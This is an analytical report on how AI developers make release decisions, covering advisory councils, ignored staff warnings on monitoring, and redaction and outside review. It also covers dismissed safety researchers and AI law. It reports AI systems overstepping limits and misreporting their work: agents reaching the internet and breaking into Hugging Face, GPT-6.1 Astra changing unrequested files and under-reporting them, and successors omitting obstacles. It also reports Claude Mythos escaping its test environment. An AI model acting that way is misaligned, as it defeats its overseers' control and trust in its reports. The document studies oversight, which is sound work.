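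Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan for an erotic mode on X in October 2025, hours after OpenAI had introduced its well-being council and without warning his staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, the council's members unanimously objected when the company briefed them in January 2026. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and thought minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

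The council had eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. When OpenAI set up the council, it said that it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the advisers had no formal way to stop the launch.

At least one of their fears was well supported. The system that estimates users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would let through about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Employees had raised other concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users giving up relationships with other people. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed the feature, but says its reasons were unrelated.

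In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It said that it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the decision. It still intended to launch the feature eventually. By September it had not set a date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

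The advisers got the result they wanted, at least for now, but they may not have caused it. OpenAI heard their objection in January but did not postpone the launch until March, and the faulty age checks might have been enough to delay it without the council. Bad publicity about the vote cannot explain the March decision, because the Journal revealed the vote only afterwards, but it may help explain why the feature had not appeared six months later. Most plausibly, the council added to doubts that OpenAI's staff and engineers already had. Showing that it had more influence would require evidence of what the executives were planning in February.

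The advice was also less useful because it came after Altman's post. By January, OpenAI could not follow it without publicly going back on its chief executive's promise. If the company had consulted the council before the post, it could have dropped the idea quietly or made reliable age checks a condition of announcing it.

### The warnings about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they thought the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, either to learn how capable they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees say that the company added no security measures as a result. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them in September, in an article that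 Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reply is included in 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report. According to the summary, employees also said that President Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. The summary does not identify which executives answered the emails.

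OpenAI had blamed the gap in its monitoring on having underestimated its models, which sounds like a failure to notice a danger. But if the emails described the same gap, two people had noticed it, and the breach was partly a failure to act on their emails. Nobody has published the emails in full, so it is unclear whether the monitoring the two had asked for would have covered the tests that went wrong.

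More monitoring might not have prevented the breach, even if the two employees had got everything they asked for. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports, from the company's technical account, that an internal team saw AI agents getting onto the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call investigated and decided that the test could continue. The monitoring worked in June, but people misjudged what it had found. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner.

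The people who gave the warning also look wiser in hindsight, because employees at a large company send executives many worried emails and journalists find out about the ones that came true. An executive who delayed a test for every such email might never finish one. But that defence would be more convincing if the executives had looked into the complaint and found it mistaken. By the employees' account, the reply they got was about the schedule and did not address their only question, which was whether the monitoring was adequate.

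Independent security researchers describe a similar experience. They told the Times they had found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that could have exposed its code and users' conversations. They say the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI says it acts promptly on such reports, as it did when American government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Those testers were invited partners in direct contact with the company, which probably helps in getting a prompt response.

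### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched 25 days earlier. It had intended to add the new model to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that major developers have rarely shelved a model on safety grounds.

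Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It went beyond what users had authorised and did not always check back with them for further directions. It also did not always report accurately what it had done. For example, an engineer who asked the model to repair one file might find that it had changed five and reported only two. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI considered the level of deception high.

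It is hard to fix these two faults and also avoid a third, "laziness". Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain told journalists developers have to find the right line between a model that stays within its task and one that avoids "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A model that asks permission at every difficulty is safe but not very useful. Where to draw the line is partly a judgement about what users will tolerate, so OpenAI could not have made the decision from the test results alone.

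Jain explained the reasons for the decision, but press accounts do not report which person or body made it, or what OpenAI's internal safety group, which only advises, recommended. OpenAI has not published the two sets of scores or said how much worse a model must do before it fails.

Of the three cases, this is still the best evidence that internal findings can stop a launch. The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, considers the suspicion that OpenAI was only trying to make its technology sound powerful, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

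But safety and commercial interests were more closely aligned than usual. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a purely commercial manager might also have held the model back. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a summer of break-ins, and in the previous week it had temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks involving external tools. Executives might have judged the same results differently in a quieter year. A model that was very useful to customers and dangerous only to other people would be a harder test of whether safety staff can prevail.

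Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company should not be making it, because its rivals have every incentive to release their own models anyway. Jackson also cites a UK AI Security Institute report, published on the day of the cancellation, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Much the same kind of finding had stopped the later launch, but this one came too late to affect Astra's release earlier in September, as the public had already been using the model for more than three weeks.

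OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions, so the advice mostly delayed a product rather than ending it. The company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. So OpenAI released a model that was still worse than its predecessor at one kind of honest reporting, having decided that the problem was small enough or the remedy good enough. Outsiders cannot tell how much had improved since GPT-6.1 because they do not have its scores.

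### Power, timing and the duty to reply

| Case | Advisers' power | When the advice came | Did anyone owe them a written answer? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | Advice only, in public | Before the decision on approval | Not to the committee, but the FDA must document its reasons | The FDA had followed 86% of votes on new drugs after a year |
| Adult mode | Advice only, in private | After the chief executive had announced the plan | No known duty | Postponed two months later, with no date by September |
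| Warnings about monitoring | None beyond raising a concern | Months before the breach, with testing under way | No known duty, though executives replied by email | No added safeguards, according to the employees |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Advice only, under OpenAI's general rules | Before the planned launch | No known duty | Cancelled, with a successor released seven weeks later |

None of these advisers could block anything, but the outcomes ranged from no response to a cancelled launch, so advisers can get what they want without a veto. A veto would have mattered most to the two employees, but a company seems very unlikely to give every engineer the power to stop a test. A more realistic remedy would have been an independent investigator who could check the monitoring.

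Early advice seems less disruptive to follow but easier to dismiss. The employees' warning came earliest and achieved the least, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong yet and a delay would have had an immediate cost. The GPT-6.1 results came late, but they described faults that testers had already observed in the finished model, after a summer in which similar faults had caused real damage. A company could make early advice harder to dismiss by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious warning, so that executives do not have to decide this with a launch date in mind.

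A duty to reply would probably have made the biggest difference in the monitoring case. Federal law requires the responsible FDA official to notify those affected of the decision within 90 days of a committee's recommendation, or explain why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the reasons for the final decision. OpenAI's executives did answer their employees, which is the main reason outsiders can now judge how they handled the warning. But replying that the schedule was tight had no consequences for them at the time. A useful rule would require them to address the substance of the concern, in this case whether the monitoring was adequate, and to send a copy of the reply to a director who could ask follow-up questions.

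If OpenAI had been required to answer in writing, it could still have kept adult mode, but somebody would have had to explain in January why the company thought the age checks were good enough when they were letting through about one minor in eight.

### How much three cases can show

All three AI cases come from OpenAI within about a year, and all became known through the press. They prove that executives can dismiss a specific warning from their own staff, and that a developer can cancel a frontier model weeks before its launch because of its own safety tests. We can't tell from these cases how often either happens, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

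Even a random sample of three cases would be too small to show much about how often advice changes a decision. If advice had changed one decision out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 91%. These cases are also far from random, because journalists chose them for being dramatic. The FDA figures rest on hundreds of votes, but they describe a public agency, and nobody knows how many of its decisions the votes changed.

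A developer could collect much better evidence of whether advice changes its decisions with little extra work. Before each review, the executive making the decision would write down what they intend to do and why. The advisers would then give their opinion without seeing the note, and the company would record the final decision next to both. After 40 or 50 reviews, it could count how often the executive and the advisers had disagreed at first and how many of those disagreements had ended in a delay, a new safeguard or a cancelled release. Executives might write down bolder plans than they had in order to look open-minded, or might grow attached to a plan once they had written it down. Giving the notes to an outside evaluator would discourage executives from misstating their plans. The company could publish the counts every year without revealing what any adviser had said.

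## What has to stay confidential

A company can easily publish yearly counts of overruled advice, but other parts of a release decision are harder to share. OpenAI's file on GPT-6 Astra presumably includes the attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, the planned launch date and messages between people who disagreed about launching. A criminal could copy the attack and an investor could trade on the date, but the messages might only embarrass their writers. If OpenAI marks the whole file confidential, outsiders can't tell which of these it is protecting.

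### Six reasons for secrecy

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would get details of training runs, such as a model's architecture and data, because these are commercially sensitive. Reports of test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent specialists, and to other developers that shared their own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow its makers' intentions is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model useful.

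The table below extends the idea to six kinds of secret and adds a date, because some secrets stop mattering within days.

| What the file contains | Who could see it safely | When it could come out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail, such as a way past a biological safeguard | Vetted specialists and government agencies used to handling such material | Perhaps never, though the conclusion can come out at once |
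| Security weaknesses | People who can fix them, and an evaluator who can check the repair | After the repair, or at a deadline agreed in advance |
| Trade secrets | Regulators, and evaluators bound by contract | When rivals know them anyway |
| Personal data | A few staff and evaluators, with names removed | Only as totals, or with the person's consent |
| Market-sensitive timing | People who need to prepare and have agreed not to trade or tell | At the announcement |
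| Candid internal argument | The people deciding, the directors and an evaluator | A summary with the decision, and the papers after a delay |

Sharing dangerous details with only the right people takes preparation. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers about a bird flu virus altered to spread between ferrets. Researchers with a legitimate need would get the full text privately. Officials struggled to find a workable way to do this, and the following March the board agreed that revised papers could be published in full. An AI developer could have the same trouble if it waits until it has a dangerous result to decide who may read it.

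Software companies have a better-tested rule for security weaknesses. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. The rule fits AI less well when a weakness has no complete fix, as with some ways of tricking a model into answering questions it is meant to refuse. Publishing how a company monitors its models carries an unusual risk, because future models may be trained on the description.

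Removing names does not make personal data anonymous. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 customers with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters soon identified one of them. A developer investigating whether its chatbot encouraged someone's suicide would have records of conversations far more revealing than those searches. It can publish how many such cases it found and let an evaluator read a sample.

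A company can legitimately keep the timing of a release secret, but only briefly. American securities rules generally stop a listed company from telling favoured investors important news early, though it may brief people who have agreed to keep the news confidential. Those rules may justify hiding next week's launch date, but they don't justify withholding a test result once the model is out.

### Does privacy make people franker?

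An engineer who thinks a launch could get people killed may write that plainly to five colleagues. If she expects a newspaper or an opposing lawyer to read it, she may soften the warning or call instead, leaving no record. But privacy also lets a group act on reasons that would sound weak in public. OpenAI's executives responded to a warning about monitoring by citing the schedule, and outsiders know this only because the New York Times saw the messages.

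The Federal Reserve offers some evidence on how publicity changes debate. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee did not know that it kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. It then began publishing the transcripts with a delay of about five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement once they knew about the transcripts. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that newer members became more conformist but also better prepared, and that the better preparation seemed to outweigh the conformity.

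Full transcripts released years later did not ruin the discussion, though the fear of losing candour is reasonable. Developers could publish much less than a transcript. A company might publish a one-page summary with each decision, giving the strongest objection and the answer to it without naming the objector, and release the papers a year or two later. Five years would be too long, since nobody would still be using the model.

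A serious accident is a good reason to open the papers sooner. American air accident investigators are not allowed to release cockpit recordings, but they publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Pilots know that investigators will listen to the recording if they crash, and that their conversations will otherwise stay private. An AI company could make its staff a similar promise.

### Letting a few outsiders read everything

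The usual compromise is to show a few outsiders the unredacted document and give everyone else a redacted one. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions could help cause a catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without the redactions, so it could judge what readers of the public version would miss. It also received further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

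The next round, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows what an outsider can say publicly after such a review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It agreed with withholding all five, though it thought Anthropic could safely have published part of one. It also said the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

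Information that was never in the report mattered more. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately and shared a draft of its own internal criticism of the report. Some answers led METR to drop or downgrade an objection. One of these answers was about an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but said staff had done a basic check of those. Another answer revealed flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. That slightly reassured METR about the model but made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

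METR published all this. It did not check whether each private answer belonged in Anthropic's report, so the number of redactions, five, was a poor guide to how much was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would not have had that reassurance.

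Publishing more than one version of a review also helps readers see what changed. METR (2026) released separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, with an appendix on the differences. In May, METR posted its original criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research beside an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic was planning. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also tried to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

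Redactions are easier to question when they are allowed only on stated grounds. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers redact the documents they must publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not simply to avoid embarrassment. They must describe and justify their redactions as far as those concerns allow. A company can call almost anything a trade secret, so stated grounds are weak protection on their own, but an outsider who has read the redacted passage can dispute the label, as METR did.

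Evaluators can also state whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's report on four companies' internal models, like the Hugging Face investigation by Wijk and colleagues, includes a statement that nothing redacted was important to the conclusions, except where noted. This covers less than a reader might assume, because METR noted a redaction in the four-company report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to the risk. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text does not note those removals. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

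The companies could not veto that report, but each had to approve any non-public information about itself. Before giving that approval, a company could withdraw without anyone knowing. METR disclosed these terms and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced them. A fuller statement would give the number of redactions and the reason for each, as METR did for Opus 4.6, and name any company that had withdrawn.

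An outside review also depends on somebody asking for one. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request one for the August 2026 report, which covers events up to July 15. METR later reviewed the section on automated research. The other sections should also have had an outside reader, especially as the trustees could have requested a review without giving up any of the company's secrets.

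### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Outside review works only if employees and evaluators can talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers had a dispute over what employees may say. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable to human monitors. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

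The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups. OpenAI answered publicly on October 9, citing "a thorough investigation" and violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but the company did not describe what any of the three had done.

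Each researcher gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak recalls that OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang's case involved an executive's email account. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that Wang had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

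According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also says that each of them broke the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader assured staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

Press reports later in October gave more detail. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a suspicion that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert through the encrypted messaging app Signal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators OpenAI had invited in after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal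 phones and found that they had set their chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal also reports that an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met was arrested before the dismissals. On September 1, The Information had published a story about a secret technique behind Astra that raised security concerns. The three deny being its source and say the story damaged their efforts to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

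A design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read falls into the overlap that Kolt and colleagues describe, because a rival would like to copy it and anyone responsible for public safety would want to know about it. On September 9 the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained to Sam Altman that changes at OpenAI had made Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. An employee may find it very hard to explain the problem to an outside evaluator without describing the design.

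The public evidence does not show who is right. Self-deleting messages are a normal precaution for confidential conversations, but they destroy the record that could have cleared the three or proved the company's case. The researchers' strongest argument is that the rules were unclear. They say OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and they asked it to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company replied that it agreed with their recommendations, which fits poorly with its claim that the policies were already clear.

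OpenAI may have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it could use the same compromise as a risk report. An independent director could read the investigation file and state whether contact with METR was among the reasons for any dismissal, without revealing any messages. OpenAI could also give the three former employees the allegations in writing, which would reveal no secrets to them, since they already know what they said.

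Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, the letter contains 11 sets of questions and asks for answers by November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

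The three researchers say that talking to outsiders was part of their job, although the lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers". A written rule on what an employee may tell an evaluator might help someone in that position more than a law protecting people who report dangers.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and has since chosen METR, among other organisations, to assess its models on site. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check, because frightened employees are unlikely to tell a reporter.

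### Who got early access to Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find serious security flaws, and it had to choose whom to help first. An accidental leak from its website's content system revealed the model to the public before the company intended. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

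Scorah and Petras (2026) report in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that Anthropic brought in 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft, along with 40 other organisations. They object that none of these was a labour union, civil society group or organisation that holds AI companies to account. The companies stood to profit from AI, and Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic.

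The case for a small group is strong where working attacks are concerned. A few companies maintain software that billions of people use, so telling them first protects far more people than telling anyone else. Every extra recipient is also another possible leak. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the repairs are finished, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is:

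1 − 0.99ⁿ

That gives about 11% for 12 organisations, 41% for 52 and 95% for 300. Scorah and Petras count hundreds of groups working on AI safety and accountability, and briefing all of them on unrepaired flaws would come close to publishing the flaws.

Scorah and Petras accept that warning the companies was right, and think some other developers would simply have released the model. They object that security engineers were the only people consulted about a technology that could also affect elections and jobs. They have an interest in the outcome, since they founded an alliance of accountability groups that would like to be consulted, but the objection doesn't depend on who is making it. A hospital workers' union wouldn't have needed the code of an attack to ask how long hospitals with old computers would stay exposed after the large companies had patched their own systems. A group chosen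 for its technical skill might not think to ask that.

Anthropic made the danger itself public, announcing, for instance, that the model had escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher. But the excluded groups had no chance to comment before the company settled who would get access and on what terms. Anthropic could have given a dozen of them a summary of the risks and the release plan that described no flaws or attacks, and asked for written comments within a week. Letting organisations apply for access, as Anthropic now does, is fairer than a handpicked list but still leaves out people who want to question the policy rather than use the model.

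### Secrets that mainly protect a reputation

The case for confidentiality is strongest for working attacks, unfixed flaws and ways past a biological safeguard, because a stranger could use them to cause harm. Identifiable personal data should also be protected, with no time limit. The case for protecting trade secrets is weaker. METR's review suggests that Anthropic used that label mostly fairly in March, but readers have this evidence only because METR had read the withheld passages.

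Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment are harder to judge. The worry that publication would speed up other developers is about safety as well as commercial interests, and it may be justified. But the redacted evidence would help outsiders estimate how close AI is to improving itself without human help. A sensible compromise would be to show the evidence to a government body and a second evaluator, and set a date for publishing it.

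OpenAI's answers to Congress after the Hugging Face break-in contain clearer examples of secrecy without much justification. Greg Casar (2026) had asked for the agents' logs, and OpenAI referred him to its own publications and the outside investigation. He replied that "six days of supervised access is not public release". OpenAI did have a case for withholding complete logs, which could contain stolen passwords and methods of attack. But Casar lists other questions that it had left unanswered, including:

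- what risk level OpenAI had assigned to the models under its safety framework, when, and who had decided;
- how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits;
- whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports claimed.

The answers would be mostly dates, job titles and counts. A criminal or a competitor would learn very little from them, though someone might find grounds for a lawsuit. Fear of liability is an understandable reason to withhold them, but doing so doesn't make the public safer.

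The same goes for some older refusals. Zico Kolter would not reveal any attack, design or customer by saying whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever delayed a release. OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1 Astra, so publishing the safety scores that led to its cancellation would mainly let outsiders judge how much better its successor was.

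## Who answers for the decision, and to whom

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not say who had decided the risk level of the models involved. The company may know and prefer not to say. Or several people may each have decided part of it, and perhaps none of them remembers making the decision. For example, one person may have chosen the tests, another read the results, and a third assumed that a research model did not need the checks OpenAI runs before a public launch.

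### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Thompson preferred to ask of each person whether they contributed to the result, by acting or failing to act, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. Several people can each be fully responsible on this test, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also to blame. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, which is simple but can mean blaming a minister for something a clerk concealed, and blaming the whole organisation, which treats a clerk who objected the same as a clerk who lied.

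The test also deals with the common excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. AI developers use a version of it when they argue that a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway. That may be a good reason to release the model, but the company still has to answer for the harm its own model causes.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, managers who withheld information, and a regulator that supervised Boeing far too loosely. Prosecutors tried one person, the technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

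Consulting more people about a model could make it even harder to hold anyone accountable for releasing it. A chief executive can point to the evaluators who found nothing alarming, and the evaluators can say they had only ten days. One remedy is to make each participant answerable for something different. An evaluator answers for whether the tests were sound, an investigator for whether a complaint got a fair hearing, and the executive for launching the model knowing what they found.

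### An executive, a board, a trust or the state

A named executive is the easiest person to question, but the people entitled to do so are mostly directors and investors, who lose money when a launch is late. Outsiders harmed by the model have no right to question the executive.

A board of directors can dismiss the executive, and its members have legal duties. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no real effort to monitor a vital safety risk. Boeing's shareholders did this after the 737 MAX crashes, and the directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021. But insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than the victims' families.

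A body with a public mission, such as Anthropic's trust or the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, is supposed to care about those families. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. But the public cannot vote such a body out, and few people outside government can question it. The foundation also held about 26% of the company at the time, so it would lose money if a cautious decision lowered the share price.

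The argument for involving the state, like the argument for public deliberation, is that people outside the companies bear the risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", just as food and drug makers cannot be the sole judges of their own products. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help both set and check the thresholds, and they don't count industry bodies funded almost entirely by developers as independent.

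That list of participants also has a problem of many hands, because the article does not specify who decides when they disagree. Governments are also short of people who understand the models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out its AI law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state's emergency services office, which receives reports of AI incidents. A regulator that recruits from such a small group will find it hard to stay independent of the companies. If an official had approved a model that later hurt someone, the company could blame the official.

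These bodies can hold one another to account. An executive can decide, a board can dismiss the executive, and a state can punish the company and remove its power to decide in an emergency. Whether this works depends on what each is entitled to know and do, which the law partly determines.

### What the law requires now

No American state requires a developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model. California's SB 53 instead makes companies' own promises enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), it must also publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical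 safety incidents. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law follows the "trust but verify" approach set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Developers know most about their models, so they design the precautions and publish the evidence, while the state and outsiders check it. This approach lets tests change with the technology, but it also lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company with a lax framework can fully comply with the law. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, but the law does not require any particular person to sign the decision.

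New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill that dealt most directly with release decisions. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than eleven weeks apart, so a yearly audit would often come after the model had already been replaced.

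The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to specifying who decides. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks a developer to assign four jobs: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and giving independent assurance that risk management works. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Before a release, the company sends the European AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk, lists conditions under which the justification would fail, and explains how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The public gets much less information. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their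 worldwide turnover and have models restricted or recalled.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and brings claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

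Bonta wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. Courts can instead count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Even if the company had to pay a large sum, the suit would not settle which executives had ignored which warnings.

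### Bills that would move the decision

The main bill on frontier models in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law. Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, among other things, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After the break-in at Hugging Face, representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and called for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee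 this Summer*).

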